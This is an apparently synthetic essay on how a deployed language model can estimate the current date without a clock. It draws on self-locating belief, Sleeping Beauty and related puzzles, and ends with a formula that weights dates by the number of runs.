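# How a language model should estimate the present date: the problem of self-locating belief

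## Why not knowing the date differs from not knowing a fact

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. Its replies depend on the input, or prompt, and on its weights, the billions of numbers that its developer adjusts while training it on a large collection of documents. The weights stay the same after training ends, for as long as anyone uses the model. The training cutoff is the date after which the training data contains little or nothing. The developer usually releases the model some months after the cutoff. The model's deployment is the period from release to retirement, when it runs for users.

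According to *Claude Fable 5*, a page by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that model's training data ends in January 2026, it was released on 9 June 2026, and it will be retired no sooner than 9 June 2027. Its knowledge was therefore more than four months old on its first day in service and will be at least sixteen months old by retirement. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives August 2023 as the cutoff for Claude Opus 3, and its *Model deprecations* shows that model retiring on 5 January 2026, about 28 months later. Claude Opus 4.1, whose full name includes the date 5 August 2025, lasted exactly one year. The training data cannot contain the retirement date, because the company sets it afterwards. A model may also be used after Anthropic retires it, because cloud companies that resell the models keep their own schedules, and Anthropic preserves the weights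 of old models and hopes to make them available again some day.

A run is one separate use of a deployed model, such as a single conversation, with no memory of other runs. Every run starts from the same weights, which don't change as the months pass. A run on release day and a run on the day before retirement therefore start out identical if their prompts are the same.

### When the date is in the prompt

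Makers of chat products deal with this by writing the date into the system prompt, a text that the operator places ahead of the user's first message. According to Anthropic's *System Prompts*, the company's website and mobile apps supply the current date this way at the start of every conversation. The October 2025 version stated the date in a plain sentence, with a slot that the software filled in as the conversation opened. The April 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.7 puts the slot inside an instruction. The model, whose reliable knowledge ends with January 2026, is told to answer as a well-informed person from that month would if they were talking to someone from the current date.

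Not every use of a model includes these system prompts. Software developers mostly use a model through an API, which lets their own programs send it text and get text back, and they write the system prompt themselves or leave it out. For example, a program that sorts a shop's e-mail may send the model only an e-mail and two lines of instructions. If the e-mail has no date, the model gets none unless the developer has also given it a tool for checking a clock. Products that carry over notes from a user's earlier chats help only a little, because the notes are added to the prompt as text and may or may not show when they were written.

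A date in the prompt can also be wrong. A developer may have typed it in by hand last spring and forgotten about it, or a tester may have made it up to see what the model does. A conversation opened on Monday and resumed on Friday may still have Monday's date at the top. Anthropic warns its models that users can add text that falsely claims to come from the company. That warning concerns attempts to change a model's conduct, but a false date is just as easy to add. Some models make the opposite mistake and disbelieve a correct date. In most chat products the stated date is very good evidence and a model should accept it, but the model still has to weigh it like the rest of the prompt.

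### What a complete history would leave out

A model running without a date lacks two kinds of information. The first is what has happened since the training cutoff, such as who won an election or what a new phone costs. These are ordinary facts, and text can supply them. In the system prompt for Claude Opus 5, for instance, Anthropic included a notice about events after the cutoff and stated that the notice was the model's only source for them. The second is when the model is running, which is easy to mistake for another fact of the first kind.

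Suppose that in one run, a language model lacks no facts, because its prompt contains a complete history of the world, past and future, with a date on every event. The history includes all the model's runs and the text that went into each. The model could look up the weather in Lisbon on any day of 2026 or 2027. But it could not look up today's weather there from the history alone, because no entry is marked as today.

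Perry's *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979) gives the best-known argument that this gap is real. An indexical is a word such as "I", "here" or "now", whose reference depends on who uses it, where and when. Perry describes a professor who wants to be on time for a department meeting and correctly believes that it starts at noon. At noon he is sitting still in his office, and then he gets up and goes. His belief that the meeting starts at noon cannot explain why he moves at that moment, since he has held it all morning. He moves because he has come to believe that the meeting starts now.

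No description can replace "now" in explaining why someone acts when he does. Suppose we say that a man got up for a meeting because he came to believe that it starts when the clock in the tower strikes twelve. He may have believed that all morning, and it gets him out of his chair only if he also believes that the clock is striking now, which is another indexical belief. Any other description fails in the same way. Perry adds that people often have no such description in mind. Someone who thinks that it is now time to rake the leaves need not be thinking of anything that is true only of this moment. Replacing "now" with a date doesn't help either, because it changes the thought. As Bradley points out in *Dynamic Beliefs and the Passage of Time*, a person who has lost track of the time may accept that Frege is writing without accepting that Frege is writing at such-and-such an hour.

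Perry argues that the professor's behaviour can't be explained by a belief in something that is true at some times and false at others, which is what a defender of plain facts might take "the meeting starts now" to express. Suppose the professor does research on indexicals and has written "My meeting starts now" on his blackboard. For hours he has believed that the sentence is true at noon. When noon comes he still believes this, correctly, but he has no more reason to get up than before unless he notices that it is noon. Perry therefore distinguishes what a person believes from the state in which the person believes it. Someone who keeps track of time goes from thinking "the meeting will begin" to "the meeting is beginning" to "the meeting has begun". All three thoughts are about the same noon, but the first leads the person to get ready, the second to walk down the hall, and the third to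 apologise.

The difference is just as practical for a language model. In a given run, a model may have no uncertainty that American tax returns for 2025 are due on 15 April 2026. Whether it should advise a user to take their time, hurry or ask about late filing depends on whether that date is far off, close or already past.

### Losing track of time

The adjustment fails if a person does not notice that time has passed. The stock example is Rip Van Winkle, the villager in Washington Irving's story who sleeps for twenty years and wakes thinking he has slept for one night. In Perry's account, Rip wakes in the same belief states he fell asleep in, but because the date has changed, those states now amount to new and mostly false beliefs, such as that he is a young man. Much of what a model learns from its training data goes out of date in the same way. Thousands of documents describe some phone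 as the newest on the market. They were right when they were written, but a model that repeats the claim eighteen months later is probably wrong.

Philosophers disagree about whether Rip, on waking, has lost his belief about the day he fell asleep. *Do Characters Play a Cognitive Role?* (Bozickovic, 2005) reviews the dispute. Suppose Rip thought "today is a nice day" on the day he fell asleep, and thinks "yesterday was a nice day" when he wakes twenty years later. His new thought is about the wrong day, and it may have rained on that day. David Kaplan found it strange to say that Rip had therefore lost his original belief. Gareth Evans did not, and compared losing track of time to losing track of an object one had been watching. Perry, in *Rip Van Winkle and Other Characters*, holds that beliefs are remarkably easy to retain and that Evans is wrong about Rip, who can still think of the day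 he remembers as "that day". Bozickovic disagrees with much of Perry's theory but also thinks that remembering the day is enough to keep the belief.

The less dramatic case of a man called Jones, which Bozickovic takes from João Branquinho, seems to support them. At two minutes to midnight, Jones thinks that today is a nice day. Three minutes later, he is unsure whether midnight has passed. He can't say whether the nice day is today or yesterday, but he surely still has the same belief about that day. If so, a model can keep its dated knowledge without knowing the present date, and only the step from "in 2025" to "last year" is at risk. Unlike Rip, Jones also knows that he has lost track. A model run without a date should be like Jones in this respect, because it can learn from its training data that models have cutoffs and that people use them for a long time afterwards.

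### Belief as placing oneself

*Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (Lewis, 1979) offers a general theory that covers such cases. Philosophers often model a belief as a set of possible worlds, where a possible world is a complete way that everything might be, past and future included. To believe that a certain glue dissolves in acetone is to take the actual world to be one of those where it does. Lewis imagines two gods who know exactly which world they live in, and so know every fact about it. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. If one of them found out, he would learn something, even though he already knew every fact about the world.

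Lewis concludes that to believe something is to ascribe a property to oneself. To believe that the glue dissolves is to ascribe to oneself the property of living in a world where it does. Living on the tallest mountain is also a property, but one god has it and the other lacks it in the same world, so it doesn't correspond to any set of worlds. Lewis's account therefore covers every factual belief as well as beliefs about who, where or when one is. Perry called the latter locating beliefs, and they are now usually called self-locating beliefs.

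Lewis refines his account to handle time with the example of an insomniac who lies awake all night wondering what time it is. The man knows who he is and that he is awake through the night of 13 to 14 February 1978. On Lewis's analysis, the ignorance belongs to a momentary slice of him, the one at 3:49 a.m., which can place the whole man in history but not itself within his night. A run of a language model relates to the model much as that slice relates to the man. The run could know the model's entire deployment, from first day to last, without knowing where in that period it falls.

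A model can therefore lack the date even if its training data is not at fault. Lewis compares an encyclopedia with a portable map that has no dot for "location of this map". The map is accurate, and printing it in more detail would not add the dot. Fuller or later training data would likewise give a model more information about the world, but each run would still need another source for the date.

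If a run of a language model has any evidence of its date, that evidence is in its prompt, and a complete history could help the run use it. Lewis borrows from Perry the case of Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in the library at Stanford, who reads a great deal, including a biography of himself, without learning who or where he is. Lingens can get out if his reading convinces him that exactly one person in the world is in the situation he sees around him, and that this person is in aisle five on the sixth floor. Similarly, a run that had the full record of its model's prompts could find the date if its own prompt occurred only once in the record. It would still need a belief about itself, that it is the run with this prompt.

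The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) points out a weakness in arguments of this kind. Real people nearly always know some description that fits only them. To describe ignorance that survives all factual knowledge, philosophers therefore have to imagine mirror-image universes or pairs of amnesiacs with identical experiences, and intuitions about such cases may not count for much. The worry has less force for language models, because indistinguishable situations are routine for them. People send the same short prompt, such as a request to translate one common word, month after month, and each time it starts a run with nothing to distinguish it from the others.

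### Centred worlds and credences

Assigning probabilities to dates requires possibilities more specific than possible worlds, because a single world contains many dates. A centred world is a possible world with one individual and one time in it marked. The idea goes back to W. V. Quine, who, as Lewis reports, was thinking about a cat that wants to escape from a dog by getting onto a roof. If a world contains two such cats, one safe on a roof and the other in a dog's jaws, the world as a whole is neither what the cat hopes for nor what it fears. Marking one of the cats settles whether that cat has escaped.

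A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Credences obey the rules of probability, so credences in mutually exclusive alternatives that cover every possibility add up to 1. Lewis observes that the usual theory of rational belief and choice hardly changes if one assigns credences to centred worlds instead of worlds. The credence that it is now March 2026 is the total credence in the centred worlds whose marked time falls in that month.

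Whether a language model has credences is open to dispute, and the word can mean at least three things. First, it can mean a literal state inside the model. Lewis held that beliefs are whatever states play the causal roles that common-sense psychology assigns to them, and one could look for such states in a network. Second, it can mean a disposition to answer, such as naming one year more often than another when a user asks. Perry took the readiness to utter a sentence as one sign of being in the matching belief state, at least in sincere adults, and in *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022) he denied ever having claimed that such a state needs an inner word for "now". Third, it can mean the credence that an ideal reasoner would have in the model's position, with the knowledge from training and the prompt as evidence. We need only this third sense to work out how a model should estimate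 the date, just as we can work out how far a medical test should raise a doctor's confidence in a diagnosis without examining the doctor. We would need experiments to find out what states a particular model has or how it tends to answer.

A small example puts these pieces together. In March 2026 someone asks a model how old a person born in June 1990 is. In March 2027 someone else sends the same model the same question, word for word, and neither prompt contains a date. The correct answer is 35 for the first run and 36 for the second. Suppose that both runs know everything about their world, *w*, including that these two runs take place and that no others receive this prompt. Two centred worlds are then left:

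- *a* = (*w*, March 2026, the first run)
- *b* = (*w*, March 2027, the second run)

The statement that the model gets this question in both months is true at both *a* and *b*, so its credence is 1. The same holds for every truth about *w*. But "it is now March 2026" is true only at *a*. If the credence in *a* is *x*, then the credence in *b* is 1 − *x*, and the answers 35 and 36 have credences *x* and 1 − *x*, respectively. No further fact about *w* could change *x*, because both runs already have all of them. Choosing *x* requires a rule for dividing credence among places within one world.

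The number *x* must also be the same in both runs. An ideal reasoner's credence depends on its evidence, which is the same in both. The model's weights and input are identical too, so its possible answers have the same probabilities, even if random sampling makes the two replies differ. A model that is certain the year is 2026 in the first run will be just as certain in the second, where it is wrong.

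In real runs, the model is also uncertain about facts about the world. Suppose it is unsure whether its maker will retire it in December 2026. That adds a world *v* in which only the March 2026 run takes place, and so a third centred world, *c* = (*v*, March 2026, the only run). The model now has to divide its credence over both which world is actual and where in that world the run is. If *w* and *v* seemed equally likely before it considered being a run with this prompt, it could give *a*, *b* and *c* a third each, or give *c* a half and divide the rest between *a* and *b*. Philosophers have disagreed for decades over which answer is right in a puzzle with this structure, the Sleeping Beauty problem.

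## Sleeping Beauty and other cases of lost time compared with a deployed model

In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters put a woman called Beauty to sleep on Sunday night and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday, talk to her and put her back to sleep. If it lands tails, they do the same on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget that waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. The two wakings feel exactly alike. The experimenters explain all this to her on Sunday, and she believes them. When she wakes during the experiment, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

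The model that may be retired in December 2026 has the same possibilities as Sleeping Beauty. Heads corresponds to early retirement, with one run on the prompt, and tails corresponds to longer deployment, with two runs.

Arnold Zuboff invented cases of this kind in unpublished work in the 1980s. In his versions, the sleeper wakes either on every day of a long period or on only one randomly chosen day in it. In 1997 the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein used the problem as an example in a paper on decisions with imperfect memory. They gave reasons for two answers and did not choose between them. Robert Stalnaker, who knew of Zuboff's cases, gave the problem its name. Philosophers took it up after *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga, 2000) defended the answer 1/3.

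### Elga's argument for 1/3

There is a quick argument for each of two answers. Beauty knew on Sunday that the coin was fair and that she would wake at least once, so waking tells her nothing new and her credence in heads should stay at 1/2. But if the experimenters repeated the procedure many times, only about a third of all the wakings would follow heads, which suggests 1/3. Elga's main argument does not depend on repetition. It compares the three situations that Beauty might be in when she wakes:

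- H1: the coin landed heads, and it is Monday
- T1: the coin landed tails, and it is Monday
- T2: the coin landed tails, and it is Tuesday

Suppose someone tells her that the coin landed tails. She is then in T1 or T2, which feel the same to her and belong to the same possible world, so she should give them equal credence. Since the news only rules out H1, it can't change how likely T1 is relative to T2, so she should also have given them equal credence before she heard it.

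Suppose someone tells her instead that it is Monday, which eliminates T2. The experimenters wake her on Monday however the coin lands, so they could wait until Monday night to toss it, and her credence should not depend on when they do. If they have yet to toss it, her credence that a fair coin will land heads should be 1/2. H1 and T1 are therefore equally likely once she knows that it is Monday, and they must have been equally likely when she woke. Her credence on waking should then be 1/3 for each of the three situations, including H1, the only one in which the coin lands heads.

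On this view, Beauty's credence in heads goes from 1/2 on Sunday to 1/3 on waking, and back to 1/2 when she learns that it is Monday. Elga grants that the drop is unusual, because nothing she learns on waking excludes a world that she thought possible on Sunday, and on Monday morning nobody has given her the drug yet. He explains that her place in time has become relevant to the coin. Any uncertainty on Sunday about whether it was 1:01 or 1:02 had no bearing on how the coin would land. On waking, her credence in heads is 1/2 if it is Monday and zero if it is Tuesday, so her overall credence has to lie in between.

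### Lewis's reply

Lewis replied to Elga in 2001 that Beauty's credence in heads when she wakes should be 1/2. *The Relevance of Self-Locating Beliefs* (Titelbaum, 2008) sets out Lewis's argument as three premises. First, Beauty's credence in heads on Sunday is 1/2. Second, the only evidence she gains by waking is that today is Monday or Tuesday. Third, only new relevant evidence changes a credence, and this evidence is not relevant to the coin. Her credence therefore stays at 1/2.

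Lewis gives H1 a credence of 1/2 and, because he agrees with Elga that T1 and T2 are equally likely, gives those two 1/4 each. If Beauty then learns that it is Monday, she rules out T2 and her credence in heads rises to (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3. This is hard to accept if the experimenters toss the coin on Monday night, because before the toss she would be 2/3 confident that a fair coin will land heads. Under Lewis's own Principal Principle, someone who knows the chance of an outcome should have a matching credence, unless she has evidence about whether it happens. Lewis has to count "it is Monday" as evidence of that kind.

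Titelbaum also objects that Lewis never explains why "today is Monday or Tuesday" is irrelevant to the coin. Lewis can't appeal to a general rule that beliefs about one's place in time never bear on other facts, because he holds that learning "today is Monday" raises the credence in heads.

Philosophers call those who answer 1/3 thirders and those who answer 1/2 halfers. Double halfers, such as Nick Bostrom, think that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/2 both before and after she learns that it is Monday. Bostrom points out that she learns both that it is Monday and that someone has told her so, and he sees no reason why the two together should favour heads. Likewise, if a run of a language model learns that it is March 2026, its credence in early retirement should be 1/2 according to Elga and the double halfers, and 2/3 according to Lewis.

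### A prisoner without a clock

The puzzle can arise without a drug or any memory loss. Frank Arntzenius's *Some Problems for Conditionalization and Reflection* (2003) describes a case in which nobody forgets anything. At 6 p.m. a prisoner knows that the light in his cell will go off at midnight if a fair coin landed heads and stay on all night if it landed tails. He has no clock. At 11:30 the light is still on, as it would be either way, but he thinks midnight may have passed. If it has, the coin landed tails, so his credence in heads should be below 1/2.

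How far his credence in heads falls below 1/2 depends on his sense of time. Let *q* be the credence he would give to its being past midnight if he ignored the light. Because the light is on, he can rule out that the coin landed heads and it is past midnight. His credence in heads is then (1 − *q*) / (2 − *q*). This is about 0.44 if *q* is 0.2, and 1/3 if *q* is 1/2, which is also Beauty's credence in heads on Elga's view.

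The case raises a problem for two widely held principles. One is Reflection, which Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984. It requires you to have a credence now if you are certain that you will have it later. Hedden's *Time-Slice Rationality* gives everyday counterexamples. Someone may expect to drink tonight and then overestimate how safely he can drive, but that is no reason for him to think now that he will drive safely. Someone eating cereal can be sure what she is having for breakfast, even if she expects to have no idea in ten years. Reflection could be restricted to exclude cases of bad judgement and lost evidence, but the prisoner's judgement is fine and he remembers everything. At six o'clock he can predict that his credence in heads will be below 1/2 at half past eleven, and it would be absurd to lower it in advance. On Elga's view, Beauty can make the same sort of prediction on Sunday.

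The other principle is Conditionalization, the standard rule for changing credences. When a person learns *E*, her new credence in any claim *H* should equal her old credence in *H* given *E*, or P₁(*H*) = P₀(*H* | *E*). The rule never reduces a credence of 1, so if the prisoner applied it to "it is now 6 p.m.", he would stay certain of that all night. If we apply it only to claims without "now", he learns no new claim of that kind when he sees the light on at half past eleven, because he knew at six that it would be on then. The rule would then keep his credence in heads at 1/2, although it should change.

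Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2004), in *Stopping to Reflect*, defend the principles against Arntzenius. They argue that the principles hold for a later time that the person will recognise when it comes, which statisticians call a stopping time. The prisoner will not recognise half past eleven when it comes, so it is not a stopping time for the prisoner.

A variation that Arntzenius credits to John Collins helps show why this matters. The prisoner has two clocks that run properly, but one is an hour ahead of the other and he has no idea which is right. When they show 11:30 and 12:30 and the light is on, he can exclude one of four equally likely combinations, heads with the faster clock right, so his credence in heads is 1/3. Reflection also implies that a person's credence now should equal her expected later credence, which is the average of the credences she may have later, weighted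 by how likely each is. This fails for the moment when the true time is 11:30. If the slower clock is right, the clocks will show 11:30 and 12:30 at that moment, and his credence will be 1/3. If the faster clock is right, they will show 10:30 and 11:30, so he will learn nothing from the light and his credence will still be 1/2. His expected credence is therefore 5/12, although his credence at the start of the evening is 1/2. He can't recognise when the true time is 11:30, but he can recognise when the slower clock shows 11:30. At that moment there is a 1/4 chance that the light will be off, which would make him certain of heads, and a 3/4 chance that it will be on, which would make his credence 1/3. His expected credence is then 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2, the same as at the start of the evening.

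So the principles still hold if one states them for times that the believer can identify, but a model can't identify the calendar date in a run whose prompt omits it. Others have wanted to go further. *The Epistemology and Auto-Epistemology of Temporal Self-Location and Forgetfulness* generalises Reflection to cover both indexical beliefs and forgetting, and *person moments make sense of anthropics*, a LessWrong post, claims that none of Arntzenius's five cases requires more than conditionalizing on evidence.

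### A run beside Beauty and the prisoner

A run of a deployed model resembles both cases, but differs from each in several ways.

| | Sleeping Beauty | The prisoner | A run of a deployed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of other occasions | A drug erases Monday's waking | Intact, but his sense of time is poor | Never forms |
| Last knew the time | On Sunday | At 6 p.m. | Never, unless the prompt supplies it |
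| Protocol | Known in full | Known in full | Known in outline at best |
| Number of occasions | One or two | One evening | Unknown, with no fixed limit |
| Order | One after another | Continuous | Many at once, over many months |
| What the subject observes | The same at each waking | The same light before and after midnight | Prompts that mostly differ and sometimes match |
| Who is involved | One person | One person | Many instances with the same weights |

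If Titelbaum is right, it makes no difference that a run has nothing to forget. He argues that the drug matters only because it leaves Beauty without a description that she knows fits today and no other day. Without the drug, she could think of Monday as "the first day on which I wake in the experiment". A copy of Beauty could have the same effect as the drug. If the coin lands tails, the experimenters could wake Beauty once and, at the same moment, wake a perfect copy of her in a room that looks the same. She would then wonder who she is instead of what day it is, but Titelbaum holds that the problem has the same structure.

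Having many runs at once does not in itself affect how a model should estimate the date. Simultaneous runs share a date, so the date can be known without identifying the particular run. The number of runs matters only if a day with more runs should get more credence than a day with fewer.

Beauty has much more information about her situation than a model has in any one run, since she knows that the coin is fair and that there will be at most two wakings. A model's training data may show roughly how long companies keep models in service, but not when this model will be retired or how many people will use it each month. The exact fractions from Beauty's case therefore don't apply to the model, but the disagreement behind them does, because the model still needs some way to weigh a world with few runs against a world with many.

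Most prompts also differ from one another, whereas Beauty's wakings are alike. Titelbaum studies a version of the story, Technicolor Beauty, in which they aren't. A friend of Beauty's on the experimental team rolls a die. If it comes up odd, he puts a red piece of paper where she will see it on Monday and a blue one on Tuesday. If it comes up even, he swaps the colours. Suppose she wakes and sees red. She can now think of today as "the red paper day", which fits only one day, and she has learned a plain fact that she wasn't sure of on Sunday, namely that she is awake on the red paper day. If the coin landed tails, she was bound to be. If it landed heads, the chance was 1/2, because the red paper had to be out on Monday. Ordinary conditionalization gives her credence in heads:

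(1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1 × 1/2) = 1/3

Beauty would have reached the same answer if she had seen blue paper. She knew that she would see one colour or the other, so Titelbaum concludes that her credence should be 1/3 even before she looks, and therefore also in the original story.

A halfer can reject that last step. Joseph Halpern's method for updating credences gives 1/2 in the original story and 1/3 in Technicolor Beauty. Titelbaum objects that even the smallest detail would then matter. A fly buzzing into the room would push Beauty's credence in heads below 1/2, unless she was certain that the same thing would happen at her other waking. The objection is more pressing for a language model. A request to translate one common word may recur in thousands of runs, while a long message about someone's garden probably occurs in only one. On Halpern's method, the model's credence in early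 retirement could differ between these two prompts, even though neither is about dates or retirement.

### A run has no Sunday

The most important difference is that Beauty knew the date before she lost track of it. When she wakes, she still knows how the experiment works and that at most two days have passed since Sunday, and she remembers that her credence in heads was 1/2. Lewis starts from that credence and asks whether anything has happened to change it. Elga has to explain why it changes even though Beauty has learned no new fact about the world. The prisoner also starts from a known time, six o'clock.

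A run has nothing comparable to start from. Even at the end of training, when the model's knowledge was most current, it had no single "today" to learn, because the training documents come from many different dates and each uses "today" for its own. Training may leave a model inclined to name a particular year, but that inclination is not a memory of having known the date. Training also leaves evidence about the date. If a model has learned about an election held in November 2025, a run can infer that it is now later than that. The run has this evidence in the present, much as a sleeper who wakes with a newspaper in his pocket has evidence about the date whether or not he remembers buying it.

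A run has no credence in early retirement before it starts, so there is no earlier credence to which Lewis's premise that only relevant new evidence changes a credence could apply. Someone who wants a halfer's answer for a run needs another starting point. They could ask how likely early retirement would be given only the model's general knowledge, leaving aside the fact that this run is taking place. The earlier assumption that *w* and *v* "seemed equally likely before it considered being a run with this prompt" has to mean this. "Before" refers to the order of the reasoning, and no earlier run or stage of training need have held that opinion.

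In *Some Rational Constraints on Self-Locating Belief*, Dorr (2008) describes ideally rational belief using a fixed distribution of credence, *C*, called the believer's priors. At any time *t*, the believer's credences are the result of conditionalizing *C* on *E*(*t*), the evidence the believer has at *t*. The formula does not use the believer's earlier credences. Credences at different times agree because they come from the same priors. For claims that do not involve "now", the later credence in a claim given the earlier evidence equals the earlier credence given the later evidence, because each is the credence *C* assigns to the claim given both bodies of evidence. A run can use the formula unchanged, since it has evidence from its prompt and training and needs only suitable priors.

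### Tying present credences to earlier ones

Titelbaum's framework, by contrast, relates credences at different times directly. His simplest example is Olga, who wakes to find her clock blinking 6 a.m. It must have reset during the night, but she is certain it is off by a few hours at most. She falls asleep again, and when she next wakes the clock reads 2 p.m. She can't use ordinary conditionalization to work out how confident she should be that it is afternoon, because when she first woke she was certain that "the clock now reads 2 p.m." was false, and a credence conditional on something with credence zero is undefined.

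Titelbaum replaces Conditionalization with two rules. Under Limited Conditionalization, a person updates in the ordinary way only if she is still certain of everything she was certain of earlier. Olga doesn't meet this condition for claims containing "now", but she does for claims such as "the second time Olga wakes, it is afternoon". Her credence in that claim should equal her earlier credence in it, conditional on the clock reading 2 p.m. at her second waking. Under the Proper Expansion Principle, she can then carry the result over to "it is now afternoon", because at each waking she can pair every claim about "now" with a claim without "now" that she is certain has the same truth value.

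Beauty can't do this on Monday morning, because she has no such description of today. Titelbaum therefore supposes that the experimenters tell her the day on Monday evening. She knows the day on both Sunday and Monday evening, and in between she learns nothing else that bears on the coin, so her credence in heads should be the same at both times. She loses no relevant certainty between Monday morning and Monday evening, so her evening credence should equal her morning credence given that it is Monday. That is higher than her unconditional morning credence, because it excludes the possibility that the coin landed tails and it is Tuesday. Her credence in heads on Monday morning must therefore be lower than it was on Sunday. The argument doesn't need the Principal Principle or the assumption that T1 and T2 are equally likely.

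The framework gives little help at the start of a run. Its two distinctive rules connect two times, so without an earlier time only the ordinary laws of probability remain, and these do not determine how to divide credence among dates. The framework becomes useful later in the run. If a model finds a date halfway through a conversation, its new credences should equal its old ones given that date. A model that reads the time at the start of a long task and then works for hours without a clock is in much the same position as the prisoner.

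### Time-slice rationality

Hedden rejects all direct requirements of this kind. He holds that what a person ought to believe at one time does not directly depend on what she believes at other times, and that her beliefs about her own past or future opinions play the same role as her beliefs about other people's opinions. He calls this view Time-Slice Rationality, where a time-slice is a person at a single moment.

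One of Hedden's reasons is that we can work out what someone ought to believe without first settling questions about personal identity. Suppose a machine in New York scans a woman's body, destroys it and creates two perfect duplicates, Lefty in Los Angeles and Righty in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either of them is the original woman. Conditionalization ties Lefty's credences to the woman's earlier ones only if Lefty is that woman. Otherwise, the rule treats her as someone who has just come into existence and places no such limit on her. Hedden argues that we need to know only what evidence Lefty has to work out what she ought to believe.

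Hedden's other reason is that what a person should believe depends on their present perspective. He uses another of Arntzenius's cases, in which a fair coin decides whether a traveller goes to Shangri-La by the mountains or by the sea. If she goes by the sea, the guardians replace her memory of the journey with a false memory of mountains as she arrives. Suppose she goes by the mountains. She is certain of this on the way, and the guardians leave her memory alone. But once she arrives, she would remember mountains whichever way she had come, so Hedden thinks her credence that she came by the mountains should fall to 1/2. Conditionalization would keep her certain, because she has learned nothing new.

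Some philosophers deny that only present evidence matters. Schwarz (2025) argues from cases in which a person's evidence gets worse over time that rationality does not always require believing in proportion to one's evidence. The best-known argument for Conditionalization is that someone who breaks the rule can accept a series of bets that is certain to lose money. Hedden replies that two people can also jointly bring about a loss without either being irrational. The dispute makes little difference for a model run that has just started, because the run has no better evidence from an earlier time and has to base its estimate on what it has now.

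Builes, in *Time-Slice Rationality and Self-Locating Belief*, argues that anyone who accepts Hedden's view should be a double halfer. Let *h* be Beauty's credence in heads, and let its inaccuracy be the square of its distance from the truth, which is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The total expected inaccuracy of her wakings is ½(1 − *h*)² + ½(2*h*²), which is lowest when *h* is 1/3. If she instead averages inaccuracy over the wakings in each world, the expected inaccuracy is ½(1 − *h*)² + ½*h*², which is lowest when *h* is 1/2.

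Builes then changes the story so that the person who wakes on Tuesday is a duplicate of Beauty. If Beauty counts only her own inaccuracy, she now has one waking to count in each world, so minimising the total also gives 1/2. The result of minimising one's own total therefore depends on whether the person who wakes on Tuesday is Beauty, which a time-slice theorist can't allow. Minimising the average gives 1/2 in both stories. Builes adds that a time-slice theorist need not accept that Beauty's credence in heads should rise on Monday evening, because Titelbaum's argument for the rise relies on the Proper Expansion Principle, a rule that connects different times.

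The accuracy argument is not conclusive, because time-slice rationality does not decide between 1/3 and 1/2. Beauty could instead add up the inaccuracy of every waking she can't distinguish from her own, no matter whose it is. This method also ignores personal identity, and it gives 1/3 in both stories. Builes answers that she should care only about the accuracy of her present moment, and that the average is the best estimate of it. But his calculation still gives heads and tails a probability of 1/2 each after she has woken, which a thirder denies.

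It does have a practical advantage for language models, because it doesn't require deciding whether two runs with the same weights are one agent or two, which nobody has settled. Builes shows how awkward it would be to need an answer. Suppose that if the coin lands tails, a surgeon replaces half of Beauty's body before Tuesday, and she is undecided whether the person who wakes then would still be her. If her credence in heads should be 1/3 if that person would be her and 1/2 if not, then while she is undecided it should be halfway between, or 5/12, and reading philosophical arguments about personal identity could change it. A model's estimate of its retirement date would likewise depend on the metaphysics of identity.

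These disputes concern how much credence to give different worlds. Elga, Lewis and Builes all divide credence equally between Monday and Tuesday given that the coin landed tails.

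## The estimate when the schedule of runs is known

A model that knows its complete schedule of runs is like Beauty once she learns that the coin landed tails. It only has to divide its credence among runs in one world. Halfers and thirders do this the same way, so this estimate of the date doesn't depend on solving the Sleeping Beauty problem.

Suppose that a model has *N* runs in total, that *n*(*t*) of them take place at date *t*, and that each run knows these numbers. Suppose also that every run gets the same prompt. A run then has *N* positions to consider and no evidence that favours any of them. If it gives each a credence of 1/*N*, its credence in a date is the sum over the runs at that date:

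P(*t*) = *n*(*t*) / *N*

Prompts differ in practice, so strictly *n*(*t*) and *N* should include only the runs that get this particular prompt. If the same fraction of runs gets it every month, say one in a thousand, that fraction cancels and counting all runs gives the same answer.

For example, a company releases a model 8 months after its training cutoff and retires it a year later. Customers run it 40 million times in the first quarter after release, then 30, 20 and 10 million times as they move to newer models. The credences for the four quarters are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If the runs are spread evenly within each quarter, the average dates of the quarters are 9.5, 12.5, 15.5 and 18.5 months after the cutoff, and the mean date is

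0.4 × 9.5 + 0.3 × 12.5 + 0.2 × 15.5 + 0.1 × 18.5 = 12.5 months after the cutoff

That is 4.5 months after release. A model that assumed the present date was its training cutoff would be wrong in every run, and by more than a year on average. If use grew from 10 to 40 million runs a quarter instead of shrinking, the formula would give a later mean date, 15.5 months after the cutoff.

### Dr Evil and the principle of indifference

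The formula depends on giving every run the same credence. Elga gives the standard argument for this in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*. Dr Evil is about to destroy the Earth from a battlestation on the moon when he receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force, which never lies. The Force has created a duplicate of him in a replica of the battlestation, with exactly the same experiences, including reading the same message. It will torture the duplicate unless he surrenders within ten minutes. Elga argues that Dr Evil should give the same credence to being the duplicate as to being Dr Evil, and so should surrender.

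The case of O'Leary, which Elga takes from Stalnaker, is closer to the problem of the date. O'Leary spends a night locked in the boot of his car. He knows that he will wake briefly at 1:00 and again at 2:00, and that by 2:00 he will have forgotten the first waking. When he wakes, his lack of any memory of an earlier waking is no evidence that it is 1:00, because he would remember none at 2:00 either. Similarly, a language model's inclination to name a certain year is no evidence about which of its runs is taking place, because every run starts with that inclination.

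Elga calls two centred worlds similar if they belong to the same possible world and the individuals marked in them are in states that feel exactly the same. His principle, Indifference, is that similar centred worlds deserve equal credence. He restricts it to a single possible world because otherwise you would have to give as much credence to being a brain in a vat with experiences like yours as to being where you think you are.

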